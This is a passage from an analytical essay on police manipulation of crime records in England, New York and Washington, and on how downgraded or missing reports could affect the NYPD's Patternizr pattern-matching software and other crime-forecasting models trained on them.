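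It is much harder to say how many of the missing crimes the police left out on purpose. HMIC attributed about half of the failures in the incident logs to poor supervision and 21% to ignorance of the rules. It also wrote to 20 witnesses who had told a parliamentary committee about pressure on crime recording, but those who replied gave it no firm evidence. In an online survey of police officers and staff, about a fifth of those involved in recording crime said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical. Better evidence is an e-mail in which an assistant chief constable told staff that burglary and robbery figures were too high and that they should investigate reports before recording them. It shows a senior officer changing how his force recorded crime in order to meet a target, but it is evidence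 about only one force.

### Comparing neighbouring categories

If police move crimes from one category to another, the first should shrink as the second grows. An outsider can look for this in published totals without reading the reports. Smith and Purtell tested for it by comparing grand and petit larceny in New York, and The Village Voice did so by counting lost-property reports. The ratio between categories can also change for innocent reasons, so a change is a reason to read the reports but does not prove manipulation.

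An outsider can also easily compare the wrong categories. The Chicago auditors considered whether police might be hiding murders as manslaughter. Of the 6,260 homicides the city had reported since 2001, only 19 were involuntary manslaughter or reckless homicide, so the auditors judged the risk low and did not examine homicides further. But *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Laurel Eckhouse, 2020) recounts a Chicago magazine investigation which found that police had classified suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations". In one case, a woman's naked body lay in an abandoned warehouse, with evidence that somebody had tied her to a chair and gagged her. Deaths classified this way are not recorded as homicides of any kind, so comparing murder with manslaughter would not have revealed them.

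### Records the police do not write

Victim surveys find far more crime than the police record, partly because many victims never go to the police. The American survey for 2012 found that the police had heard about only 44% of violent crimes. A large gap between a survey and the police count is therefore normal even where every officer is honest.

A fairer comparison uses only the crimes that surveyed victims say they reported to the police. In England and Wales, police records contained about 50 to 60% of these until 1999. The share rose above 90% by 2004, after a new national recording standard and the start of outside audits, then fell to about 70% by 2012/13. HMIC thinks the end of the audits in 2007 probably contributed to the decline, as performance targets took hold. By 2013/14 the share had risen to about 81%, the same as in HMIC's audit. The survey and the audit cover somewhat different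 crimes, so the exact match is partly luck, but two such different methods would be unlikely to both show such a large shortfall if none existed.

The survey cannot show where the shortfall arose. Even with about 35,000 households a year, it is too small to give a reliable figure for one police force, let alone one station. It also leaves out crimes against businesses and some other kinds of crime.

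Hospital records are more local, and hospital staff have no stake in a precinct's totals. The records don't help with theft, but they can reveal assaults that the police never recorded, though only if the victim sought treatment and somebody noted the cause of the injury. A change in how hospitals code injuries can also look like a change in violence, as New York's emergency-department figures showed.

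Emergency calls are the easiest to match with individual police reports. A burglary call with no corresponding report is worth checking, though the caller may have been mistaken, or several neighbours may have called about the same break-in. Call records, like the incident logs in England and Wales, are useful because they are made before an officer at the scene decides whether there was a crime.

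Two official counts of the same crime can differ without anyone having altered the records. For 2025, Washington's police counted 126 homicides, while the FBI's database showed 116 for the city. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General says that each count is correct under its own rules, which differ on definitions, dates and which agencies' cases to include.

### Statistical signs of alteration

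Altering records sometimes leaves a pattern across many of them. If officers were marking down stolen goods to stay under New York's $1,000 threshold for grand larceny, there might be a cluster of thefts valued just below it and a gap just above. But victims also tend to give round numbers, and a theft of exactly $1,000 is ordinarily petit larceny, so some clustering would occur even if no records were altered. A researcher would have to compare the clustering near $1,000 with that at other round numbers, or at the same value in a place with a different threshold.

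Eckhouse looked for manipulation across the country in the share of reported rapes that police declared "unfounded". American police use this term when they conclude that a reported crime did not happen, and the FBI publishes the number of such decisions. Police can in principle declare any crime unfounded, but Eckhouse argues that it is easier with rape, because the mistaken belief that false reports are common gives officers a ready excuse. If CompStat leads police to manipulate records, the share of rapes declared unfounded should rise when a department adopts it.

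She collected adoption dates for large American cities and combined them with FBI data for 1990 to 2013, which gave her 900 city-years for this test. Her statistical model was, in outline:

share unfounded = effect of CompStat + city effect + year effect + controls + error

The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them at once. The method then measures whether the share changed within a city after it adopted CompStat, compared with cities that had not adopted it or had done so at another time. It allows for some reports being correctly marked unfounded, as long as the share of reports that really are unfounded did not happen to jump when CompStat arrived.

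The share of rape reports classified as unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 6.8%. In a city with 1,000 reported rapes, that would mean about 87 unfounded reports instead of 68. With controls for population and racial composition, the estimated increase was 1.6 points.

To test whether CompStat had simply led departments to keep better records of how cases ended, Eckhouse ran the same analysis on car theft and murder. Car owners sometimes make false reports, often to claim insurance, but police have no comparable excuse for dismissing an honest one, and a murder is hard to dismiss at all. Better record-keeping should have changed the figures for these crimes too, but she found no statistically significant change in either. The contrast with rape is less sharp than she suggests. She describes these estimates as an order of magnitude smaller than the one for rape, but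 her table gives increases of 0.3 to 0.5 points for car theft and decreases of 0.6 to 0.7 points for murder.

The test also cannot rule out a change that affected only rape cases. For instance, a department might have reorganised its sex-crimes unit at about the time it brought in CompStat. Eckhouse considers her result a lower bound on manipulation, because the FBI data do not show downgraded crimes or reports that officers never took. It is a lower bound only if manipulation caused the rise in unfounded cases. Her study is good evidence that the handling of rape reports changed with CompStat, and manipulation is a plausible explanation, but the study cannot identify which reports, if any, were altered.

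### Ordinary revision in New York

Hall compared the NYPD's first published count of major felonies with later counts for 95 months from 2018 to 2025. The later count was higher for every month, by 2.7% on average. Much of this pattern has an innocent explanation, so it does not by itself prove manipulation.

Murder counts rise by an average of 13.5%, largely because some victims die weeks after an attack or a medical examiner takes months to determine the cause of death. Felony assaults rise by 4.4% as medical records show serious injuries. Car thefts usually fall by about 1%, because some missing cars had been towed or parked somewhere else. An outsider who knows how these crimes are discovered could predict the direction of each change.

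Revision can still make an announcement misleading, even if nobody falsifies anything. In March 2026 the department said that major crime in February had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It compared a new count with the revised figure for February 2025, which was 8,250, so the new count must have been about 7,590. If the new count later rises by 5.5%, as the count for February 2025 did, it will reach about 8,010, and the fall will shrink to 3%.

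Gothamist compared the original and audited NYPD figures for the second quarter of 2025 and found that only the number of shooting incidents had not changed. The NYPD's claim that the first half of 2026 had the fewest shootings of any first half on record is therefore less likely to need revision than its claim that the same period had the fewest murders.

The size of a revision is a poor measure of manipulation. If auditors correct a felony that an officer deliberately recorded as a misdemeanour, the total rises, just as it does when an honest officer upgrades an assault after learning that the victim's jaw was broken. If nobody catches the false record, there is no revision at all. The average upward revision to subway crime figures grew from 2.2% in 2018–2022 to 11.2% in 2025. In March 2025 the department removed the commander of a transit district in Queens after an internal audit of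 particular reports. He had allegedly told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify complaints. The department confirmed that somebody had intentionally misclassified a "handful" of reports, but said they had little effect on the district's totals. Hall suggests that the growing revisions might reflect similar pressure elsewhere, closer auditing, or patrol officers who were new to subway crime, and says that it is impossible to tell which from the data.

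### The Washington case

In 2025 the head of the police union in Washington, D.C., alleged that supervisors were having officers record serious crimes as lesser ones. The dispute became national in August, when President Donald Trump, who had called the city's crime figures false, took temporary control of its police. Congress and federal prosecutors began inquiries.

In an interim report published on 14 December, staff of the Republican-led House oversight committee accused the police chief of undermining the accuracy of crime data. Five days later the committee's Democratic staff published their own report, in which they called the claims against the department false and said that crime had fallen significantly since 2023. The US Attorney's Office drafted a memorandum on its investigation. The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said that her office had found a significant number of misclassified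 reports but that the conduct did not justify criminal charges.

On 22 December Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the city's inspector general to examine the allegations. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined whether the department had adequate controls on its crime data from 2015 to 2025, rather than repeat the other inquiries. Its staff conducted 30 interviews, went out with patrol officers and studied a sample of reports. They published their findings in July 2026.

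The review unit that the police closed in 2013 was outside the patrol chain of command. It could send reports back to officers and had the final say in disputes about classification. After it closed, district commanders and their supervisors became responsible for finding errors. The department's records system also let authorised users change the category of an approved report without a second approval and without notifying the officer who wrote it. Staff used this feature to correct data for the FBI, but someone could also have used it to downgrade a crime. The system logged each change, but no unit routinely reviewed the logs. An investigator could use them to trace later changes, but not to discover what an officer had left out of the original report.

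Some interviewees said that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends they expected or wanted. This testimony is relevant, but according to the report, the inspector general did not set out to test it against individual cases or to establish whether past figures were reliable. Some coverage nevertheless described the figures as rigged. The report shows that people could have altered records with little risk of detection, but it does not establish whether anyone did so deliberately.

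The inspector general made five recommendations: create a permanent, independent review of crime reports; control who can change records; update the rules on classification; regularly assess the risks to crime data; and check every year that the department's policies are accurate. The police agreed to all five but refused to include emergency-call data in the new review. They argued that call operators have no training in the city's criminal code and use only broad categories, so an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion.

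That is a good reason not to judge an officer's classification by the operator's, but a weaker reason to ignore the calls, because they can also show whether a report is missing. In August 2025 a Washington police supervisor thought three calls were about one event and told a dispatcher to record them under a single number. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries. The inspector general asked the police to reconsider and to compare calls with reports periodically. The results from England and Wales support that request, since the police there misclassified only 4% of the crimes they recorded but failed to record 19% of those reported to them.

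## What did Patternizr learn from, and did altered reports reach it?

Patternizr is the NYPD's software for linking crimes that the same person may have committed. The NYPD trained it on its own reports of burglary, robbery and grand larceny from 2006 to 2015. Officers were altering reports in those years, so some crimes were almost certainly missing from the files and others were probably recorded in altered form. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affected Patternizr.

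Most of what outsiders know about Patternizr's design comes from its two developers, Chohlas-Wood and Levine, who worked for the department. Their 2019 paper, *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*, describes the software's features, training data and test results.

### From one report to a ranked list

In police usage, a pattern is a set of crimes committed by the same person or group. Once investigators recognise a pattern, they can combine the evidence from all its crimes, and one detective often takes over all the cases. Before Patternizr, finding a pattern depended largely on memory. An investigator read a new complaint report and tried to recall similar ones, mostly recent cases from the same precinct. Patterns that spanned several precincts or a long period were easy to miss.

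An analyst using Patternizr starts from one complaint, called the seed. Patternizr then lists other complaints of the same type, ranked by a similarity score between 0 and 1. The analyst can filter the list by distance, date, type of premises or words in the text, and can compare any result side by side with the seed. If some of the crimes seem to belong together, the analyst proposes a pattern, which a specialist unit must approve before it becomes official.

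The department calculates the scores in advance. Three times a day, its computers compare every new or revised complaint with all the earlier ones in the file. The first round of comparisons took 19.4 days on about 1,600 processor cores. It covered ten years of burglaries and robberies but only three years of grand larcenies.

Patternizr has a separate model for each of the three crime types, and each model compares crimes only with others of the same type. None of the models covers petit larcenies.

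The models compare two complaints using 39 features, each of which measures how alike the complaints are in some respect.

| Kind of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 8 | Distance between the crimes; how common crime is at each place |
| Date and time | 7 | Days between the crimes; similarity in time of day |
| Category | 9 | Crime classification; weapon; type of premises |
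| Suspects and victims | 5 | Height and weight; use of force; difference in the number of suspects |
| Text | 10 | Similarity of the narratives and of the property taken |

The category features give two crimes more credit for sharing something rare. If the categories differ, the similarity is zero. If they match, it is

similarity = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of reports in the file and n is the number in a category. The sum covers the shared category and every other category that is no more common. Suppose a file of 1,000 robberies contains 600 street robberies, 300 robberies of businesses and 100 robberies that began as shoplifting. Two robberies that both began as shoplifting have a similarity of 1 − (100 × 99)/(1,000 × 999), or 0.99. For two street robberies the sum includes all three categories, and the similarity is only 0.54.

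The text features also give more weight to rare words. In the robbery and grand larceny models, a word has more weight if it appears often in a report but in few others. A separate feature counts unusual words that the two complaints share but that never appeared in the training data.

The developers left the suspect's race and gender out of the models' 39 features. They also left out the precinct, because they wanted the models to find patterns that cross precinct boundaries. The value of the stolen goods is not among the features either, although it often determines whether a theft enters the grand larceny file.

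### How the developers trained the models

Chohlas-Wood and Levine used about 10,000 patterns of each crime type from 2006 to 2015 as examples of crimes that belong together. Investigators had identified many of these patterns by hand. The developers built the rest from arrest records, treating crimes of the same type as linked if officers had arrested the same person for them within two days. The patterns contained about 30,000 complaints of each type, or roughly three per pattern. The department had recorded between 200,000 and 400,000 complaints of each type over the decade, so most belonged to no known pattern.

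The models also needed examples of unrelated pairs. Two burglaries chosen at random are usually far apart in place and time, so a model trained on random pairs could tell them from real patterns by distance and date alone. The developers therefore included extra pairs that were close in place or time, matching each crime in a pattern with a random 2% of the unrelated crimes within 3,500 feet and 0.1% of the unrelated crimes within 80 days. They then added a larger number of distant pairs. They adjusted the method until the models gave the other features about as much weight as distance and time.

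After a further random cut to fit the data into memory, each model had 20 to 32 million training pairs. True matches made up 0.2% of the burglary pairs, 0.08% of the robbery pairs and 0.06% of the grand larceny pairs. The label "unrelated" meant only that no investigator or arrest had connected the two crimes.

Each model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a pair of complaints, such as whether the crimes happened less than 1,000 feet apart. To build a tree, the training program finds the feature and cut-off that best separate matches from unrelated pairs, splits the data there, and repeats this within each part. It judges a split by the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of matches in a group. In a group that is half matches, the index is 0.5. If a test divides that group into one with 90% matches and one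 with 10%, the index for each falls to 0.18, so the test is useful.

A single tree can easily fit coincidences in its training data. A random forest reduces this risk by building each tree from a different random sample of pairs and considering only a random selection of features at each split. Patternizr's forests have up to 220 trees, which together produce the similarity score. Trees can also capture combinations of features. For example, distance can count for more in one kind of grand larceny than in another, because pickpockets may return to the same street corner while shoplifters work across the city.

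The score is useful for ranking complaints, but it is not a true probability. The developers chose the mix of matching and unrelated pairs, so a score of 0.5 does not mean an even chance that one person committed both crimes.

### How well the models rebuilt known patterns

The developers tested each model on 150 patterns kept out of its training. They picked one crime from each pattern as the seed and checked how high the model ranked the others among all the complaints of that type. The table gives the results, with 95% ranges in brackets.

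| Crime type | Patterns fully rebuilt | Patterns with a match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% (29–45%) | 82% (76–88%) |
| Robbery | 26% (19–33%) | 78% (71–84%) |
| Grand larceny | 27% (20–34%) | 76% (69–83%) |

A model fully rebuilt a pattern if it ranked every other crime in the pattern above every complaint outside it. This is hard when the file holds hundreds of thousands of complaints. The top-ten figures matter more to an analyst, who needs only one good match to start an inquiry.

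Chohlas-Wood and Levine also compared the models with a simple imitation of the old method, in which an investigator works through complaints from the same precinct, starting with those closest in time to the seed. Patternizr usually ranked the linked crimes higher. In all three models, the most important features included distance, the number of days between the crimes, and the narrative.

The department began using Patternizr in December 2016 and hired about 100 civilian crime analysts the following year. In the first half of 2018, staff ran about 400 complaints a week through it, around 30% of recorded burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies. Analysts used it to create more than 90 preliminary patterns a week. The paper does not report how many of these specialist units later approved or how many led to arrests.

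### What the dates establish

The training years cover the best-documented cases of alteration in New York, including those in the 81st Precinct, the shortfalls that the former prosecutors estimated for 2009 and 2010, and the 55 mishandled complaints in the Bronx in 2014. This overlap is strong evidence that the files had gaps, but it does not show that any particular altered report belonged to a pattern or that Patternizr works less well as a result.

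Chohlas-Wood and Levine do not discuss downgraded or altered reports in their main text or the two mathematical appendices. They mention CompStat only as an earlier example of the department's data-driven tools.

New York City requires its agencies to describe their algorithmic tools every year, and the Patternizr entries for 2024 and 2025 do not mention altered reports. For 2024, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) listed the same patterns from 2006 to 2015 as the training data and described the year's only update as "routine maintenance". NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) has the same description for 2025, so the tool was still in use.

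The police have probably not retrained the models on newer reports, though the entries do not rule it out. Other agencies do disclose retraining. For example, the city's child-welfare agency reported that it had retrained one of its models in 2025, partly because policies and practices had changed, and gave new dates for the training data.

Chohlas-Wood has since left the department. In *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, a 2026 article in Vital City, he wrote that the department's official position as of March 2025 was that it had not permanently adopted any new AI system since Patternizr. He also warned that automated systems can perpetuate biases in their training data, but did not apply the warning to Patternizr or to crime reports.

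### Where an altered report goes

The effect of an alteration on Patternizr depends mainly on which file the crime ends up in.

| What the police did | Where the crime went | Effect on Patternizr |
|---|---|---|
| Took no report | No file | No model can use it |
| Recorded a grand larceny as petit larceny or lost property | A file that Patternizr does not search | The grand larceny model loses it |
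| Recorded a burglary as criminal trespass | A file that Patternizr does not search | The burglary model loses it |
| Recorded a robbery as petit larceny | A file that Patternizr does not search | The robbery model loses it |
| Recorded a robbery as grand larceny | The grand larceny file | The robbery model loses it, and the grand larceny model gains a misleading report |

In most of these cases the altered report never reaches the models. A crime missing from the file cannot be used to train a model, serve as a seed or appear on an analyst's list. An auditor can later correct the category only if a report exists. The next update can then add the crime to the list, because the department rescores revised complaints.

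A robbery recorded as grand larceny still reaches Patternizr, but with false information. The officer has to leave out the force, and may also leave out a weapon or some of the attackers. These changes affect several features, including the crime classification, the use of force, the number of suspects and the similarity of the narratives. The grand larceny model then compares the report with ordinary thefts and does not search the file that contains the robber's other crimes.

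Location and time are much less exposed to manipulation, because an officer can turn a robbery into a larceny without changing where or when it happened. The distance and number of days between crimes are among the most important features in all three models. But the narrative is also important, and it is the part an officer is most likely to rewrite.

Altered reports can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a robber commits two similar crimes, and the police record both as grand larcenies but strip one narrative of the details that would have connected them. Investigators may then fail to link the two, and the developers' method would label them unrelated. If the pair entered the training data, the model would learn from a false negative.

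The way the developers chose unrelated pairs kept this problem small. Every such pair included a crime from a known pattern, so if investigators had linked none of an offender's crimes, no pair of those crimes could enter the training data with the wrong label. If one of the offender's crimes was in a known pattern, a missed match within 3,500 feet had only about a 2% chance of being drawn.

Suppose the burglary data contained 50,000 known matches, and investigators had missed another 50,000 that were close to crimes in known patterns. About 1,000 of the missed matches would enter the training data labelled as unrelated pairs, or one for every 50 correct matches. The model might score such pairs slightly too low, but their order on the list would probably change little. Alteration would also not explain most of the missed matches, because investigators working from memory missed many links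 between accurate reports.

### How many links a pattern loses

Removing a crime from the file damages patterns more than a simple count, because a link needs two crimes. Suppose police downgrade each crime with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and every downgraded crime leaves the file. The chance that both crimes in a pair stay in the file is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so losing 10% of the crimes means losing 19% of the links. For a five-crime pattern, the chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

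A pattern that has lost some of its crimes can still be useful, because the model can learn from the link between any two that remain. At least two of the five crimes would remain more than 99.9% of the time. Patternizr's training patterns had about three crimes on average, and a three-crime pattern would keep all three 73% of the time and at least two 97% of the time.

The real losses were probably not independent, because some precincts altered more reports than others. Suppose instead that one precinct in five downgrades half its crimes and the others downgrade none. If all precincts have the same number of crimes, the citywide rate is still 10%. The table shows the effect on patterns within a single precinct.

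| How downgrading is spread | Pairs that survive | Five-crime patterns that survive whole |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every precinct | 81% | 59% |
| 50% in one precinct in five: citywide average | 85% | 81% |
| 50% in one precinct in five: the downgrading precinct | 25% | 3% |

If the downgrading is concentrated in one precinct, more patterns stay whole across the city, but nearly all the long patterns in that precinct lose at least one crime. Even there, about 81% of five-crime patterns would keep at least two crimes. The trained model might rank complaints almost as well as before, since it would have learned from the other four precincts. But an analyst investigating a burglar in that precinct would be searching a file missing half the burglaries.

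Clustering does not protect patterns that cross precinct boundaries. If an offender's five crimes fall in five precincts chosen at random, each crime again has a 10% chance of disappearing, and the pattern stays complete 59% of the time. The developers particularly wanted Patternizr to find such patterns because investigators had found them hard to spot.

The 10% rate is only an illustration. The former prosecutors estimated that the police had recorded more than 2,000 grand larcenies as something else in 2009. New Yorkers reported over 44,000 grand larcenies in 2016, and if the total in 2009 was similar, about 4% were missing from the category. At that rate, about 92% of pairs would remain. The estimate includes honest mistakes and leaves out reports that were never written, so deliberate alteration could have removed fewer or more crimes than estimated.

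### Why the tests could not reveal the loss

The developers tested Patternizr on patterns from the same records they used for training. Suppose a burglar committed five burglaries, and an officer recorded one as criminal trespass. The official pattern would contain only four crimes. If one of them was the seed and the model ranked the other three at the top, the pattern would count as fully rebuilt, even though it lacked the misrecorded burglary.

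Chohlas-Wood and Levine think their test results probably understate Patternizr's performance, because investigators must have missed some true matches. If the model ranks one of these crimes near the top, the test counts a correct match as an error. This is a reasonable point about crimes that are in the file. But the test doesn't penalise Patternizr for failing to find crimes that are absent from the file, so the results can also overstate the share of an offender's crimes that it finds.

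The results in the table are therefore sound evidence that the models can recover patterns the department already knew about, but weaker evidence of how many of an offender's actual crimes an analyst will find.

### The comparisons that users asked for

Patternizr's users wanted the grand larceny model to search petit larcenies as well, and they wanted to compare robberies with grand larcenies. Chohlas-Wood and Levine report both requests and say they were considering the changes for a second version.

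The users had good reason to ask even if every report was accurate. The same thief may steal a phone worth $900 on Monday and one worth $1,100 on Tuesday, which puts the two thefts on opposite sides of the $1,000 boundary. A theft can also become a robbery if a shop assistant tries to stop it. Officers also downgrade crimes across these two boundaries, so Patternizr was weakest where its records were least reliable.

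The paper's success story involves a pattern that included both robberies and larcenies. An analyst was examining a robbery in which a man stealing power drills had injured a shop employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr found another robbery in a distant precinct, where the thief had also taken a drill and threatened an employee with a needle. Investigators added two larcenies to the pattern and arrested a man, who pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault. The robbery model could not have found the larcenies, and the paper does not explain how investigators found them.

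The match depended on an accurate account of the force. If the officer in the distant precinct had left out the threat, the report would have described only the theft of a drill. Given what drills cost, that would probably have been recorded as a petit larceny, which Patternizr could not have listed. There is no sign that anyone altered the reports in this case.

Adding petit larcenies would make Patternizr less vulnerable to downgrading, because analysts could find an undervalued theft without knowing that anyone had undervalued it. It would not recover thefts recorded as lost property or crimes with no report. It would also take more computation. On the city's 2004 figures, a file of both kinds of larceny would have been 2.75 times as large as the grand larceny file and would have contained about 7.6 times as many pairs to compare. The city's descriptions of Patternizr for 2024 and 2025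 still list only the original three crime types.

### The "dirty data" argument

The best-known argument against training police software on such records is *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), which appeared in the same year as the Patternizr paper. It defines "dirty data" as data produced or influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful police practices. The definition includes both crime figures that police manipulated and records of arrests in which officers had planted evidence.

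"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" examined 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under an official investigation, court order or settlement over police misconduct. It compared the dates of the misconduct with the dates of the data available to each system. In nine jurisdictions, data from the period of misconduct had been available to train or inform the system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

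An overlap in dates shows that a system could have used bad data. Richardson and colleagues found more direct evidence in some places than in others, and often blamed secrecy for the uncertainty. In Los Angeles, for example, police wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error came to light only in 2015. By then the department was working with PredPol, a company whose software predicts where crimes will happen. Richardson and colleagues say no evidence confirms whether PredPol's system used the faulty records.

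"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" discusses New York's manipulated crime figures in its introduction, citing the survey of retired captains. It says that the review by former prosecutors later confirmed the manipulation. That claim is too strong, because the review's estimates did not separate deliberate changes from mistakes. The paper's formal entry for New York is based instead on the unconstitutional and racially biased stops, searches and arrests of 2003 to 2012. The entry does not mention Patternizr, though it names three other systems or projects, including a 2015 trial of HunchLab, which forecasts where crime will occur.

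The study is therefore not direct evidence about Patternizr, whose developers do not describe using records of street stops. Unlawful police activity could have influenced Patternizr through arrests, because the developers used arrests to link crimes and included the time between an arrest and a later crime as a feature. But most of its information came from complaint reports, which usually begin with a victim reporting a crime.

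Two of the study's general arguments still apply. Richardson and colleagues doubt that developers can separate good police data from bad when the process that produced both is suspect. That doubt is only partly justified for complaint reports, because a report with the wrong category can still give the right place and time, and those details remain usable.

Their argument about missing records is harder to answer. They write that "the absence of data is as significant as its creation," and they see no technical remedy for missing data. Patternizr is a good example, since adjusting a random forest cannot produce a burglary report that an officer never wrote. They also note briefly that underreported crime can lead to too little policing, though they consider the heavy policing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods the more serious injustice.

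### Griffard's critique of Patternizr

Molly Griffard, then a fellow at New York's Legal Aid Society, wrote *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?* (2019) in response to the Patternizr developers' claim that their tool was fair. She was mainly concerned that the tool might cast suspicion on innocent people.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine tested whether the models recommended pairs involving suspects of a particular race more often than random pairing would, and found no evidence of this. Griffard objects that the underlying crime data probably over-represent Black and Latino men, because of heavier policing and biased reporting. Random pairs come from the same data, so the test would not detect a bias already in them. Similarly, the accuracy test would not detect crimes missing from the data.

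She also doubts that removing race from the models' features keeps it from influencing them. A narrative might include a phrase such as "dark complexion", which would enter the models through the text features. An analyst who opens two reports can also see the suspects' recorded race. Because the software has already suggested a match, the analyst may treat a shared race as stronger confirmation than it is.

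Griffard's examples of bad data are honest mistakes. If a shoplifter stole yarn and threatened somebody with a knitting needle, but the officer wrote only "needle", Patternizr might link the crime to the man who stole drills. If an officer types "drinl", the model cannot determine whether the thief took a drill or a drink. A single typing error is unlikely to matter much because the model has 39 features, but if an officer misspelled a word the same way in two reports, the feature for rare shared words could count the misspelling as evidence that the crimes were linked.

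She expects analysts to catch some of these errors but thinks that automation bias and confirmation bias will hinder them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, and confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She cites general research on both, not a study of Patternizr's users, and gives no case in which the software led to a wrongful arrest. The police had made public only two examples of its use, so she had little to examine.

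Griffard found no sign that anyone outside the department had assessed Patternizr. She called for an audit and a public debate, and argued that legislators could reasonably ban such tools. She also wanted prosecutors to tell defendants when Patternizr had contributed to their cases, and said police should never treat its score as evidence in its own right.

### How much the gaps could matter

Griffard worries mostly about false links, but downgraded reports mostly cause missed links. Human review is much better at catching false links than missed ones. An analyst can read two reports and decide that different people committed the crimes, and the specialist unit can reject a link the analyst proposes. But neither can approve a link to a report that is missing from the software's list unless an analyst finds it by searching other files by hand. Automation bias may make that search less likely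 if the software has already produced ten plausible results.

Patternizr also lacks one danger of the systems that Richardson and colleagues studied. If a precinct hides its robberies, a system that forecasts crime by location may rate the precinct's streets as safer than they are. Griffard points out that Patternizr predicts neither where crimes will happen nor who will be involved in them. Missing reports would instead harm individual investigations. For example, detectives might treat a burglary as a single crime because the burglar's other break-ins are missing from the file.

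Most of the reports were probably sound. The department's audits found few errors. They missed some kinds of alteration, but no inquiry has suggested that most reports were false. Reports in known patterns may have been more accurate than the rest, because detectives had reason to read them closely. The models therefore probably learned mainly from real links, and altered reports probably limited what Patternizr could find more than they distorted how it ranked complaints. This judgement is based on Patternizr's design, and no experiment has tested it.

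The department could test part of this with records it already has. Analysts could take the grand larcenies that auditors found recorded as petit larceny, run the corrected reports through Patternizr and count how many belong to known patterns. The count would roughly estimate how many links remain hidden in the downgraded thefts that auditors never sampled, but it would not cover crimes that no officer wrote down.

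## When do altered records mislead a learned model?

Patternizr compares one report with another, so most downgraded crimes dropped out of its files. Missing reports are more likely to mislead a model that forecasts how many thefts each precinct will have, because it has to learn how often thefts happen from how often officers recorded them. Such a model is more likely to be misled if some precincts are missing a larger share of their reports than others than if many reports are missing at the same rate everywhere.

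### The recording rate

Let x be a situation, described by the model's features, such as a precinct and an hour of the day. Let p(x) be the true chance of a theft in that situation, and let s(x) be the recording rate, the share of such thefts that enter the record as thefts. If nobody records a theft that did not happen, then

recorded chance of a theft = s(x) × p(x)

If there is a theft on a certain street on 10% of nights and officers record 70% of those thefts, the record will show a theft on 7% of nights. Multiplying by the recording rate also works for expected numbers of thefts. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives this formula for positive-unlabelled data, in which a "yes" is reliable but a missing "yes" could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it.

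The recording rate, s, depends on both the victim reporting the theft and the police recording it. If victims report 60% of thefts and officers correctly record 90% of those, s is 54%. Downgrading affects only the second step, although officers can also affect the first by discouraging victims. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) makes the same distinction but then treats the two steps as one, because separate figures are almost impossible to get from a local police force.

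The formula fits a category that loses crimes to downgrading, but not the category that gains them. If officers record some robberies as grand larcenies, the larceny file contains false entries and its total may be too high.

### Equal and unequal rates

Suppose precinct A has 100 thefts a month, precinct B has 80, and both record 70% of them. The record shows 70 and 56. Both figures are too low, but A is still ahead by the same proportion. A department can therefore use the record to send extra patrols to the busier precinct, but it will hire too few detectives if it uses the same figures to decide how many it needs. A single outside estimate of s, the share of thefts recorded, would correct both figures.

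Now suppose A's commander is under more pressure, so that A records 70% of its thefts and B records 95%.

| Precinct | True thefts | Recording rate | Recorded thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| B | 80 | 95% | 76 |

The record now puts the precincts in the wrong order. This happens whenever the ratio of A's recording rate to B's is less than the ratio of B's true thefts to A's. With B recording 95%, A's rate has to fall below 76%. If A had 200 thefts, its rate would have to fall below 38%, so unequal recording mostly swaps precincts with fairly similar numbers of thefts. Gaps of a few per cent, like those the former prosecutors estimated for some categories in New York, would reorder only precincts with nearly equal numbers.

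Recording rates can differ much more between types of crime. HMIC found that police in England and Wales recorded 67% of reported violent offences and 89% of reported burglaries. At those rates, if a town's residents reported 100 violent offences and 80 burglaries, the police would record 67 violent offences and 71 burglaries.

Researchers can easily miss this problem if they assume that reporting rates are the same everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates police forecasting in Baltimore, applies one rate to every neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. A single rate cannot change the expected order of the neighbourhoods, so the study could not measure the effect of unequal reporting.

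### Why more data does not help

More data reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a recording rate that is always lower in one precinct. If thefts occur independently, the recorded monthly totals will vary around 70 for A and 76 for B. B's total will be higher in only about two months out of three, so a model with one month of data should assign a substantial probability to each precinct having more thefts. After 100 months, the totals will be about 7,000 and 7,600. The expected gap is then five times its standard error, and the model will assign a probability close to 1 to B having more thefts.

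A held-out test on the same record would favour a model that makes this mistake. Suppose one model predicts 70 thefts for A and 76 for B, and another predicts the true figures of 100 and 80. On months kept out of training, the first model will match the record on average, while the second will appear to overestimate A by 30 and B by 4, so the engineers would choose the first.

*Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way of testing a crime model as comparing its predictions with the crimes observed in a later period. In practice, "observed" means recorded. This test can expose under-recording only if recording has changed in the meantime. If an outside audit raised A's recording rate to 95%, its monthly total would jump to 95 and the model's forecast of 70 would look too low, but the engineers might well conclude that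 thefts in A had risen.

### Levitt's distinction

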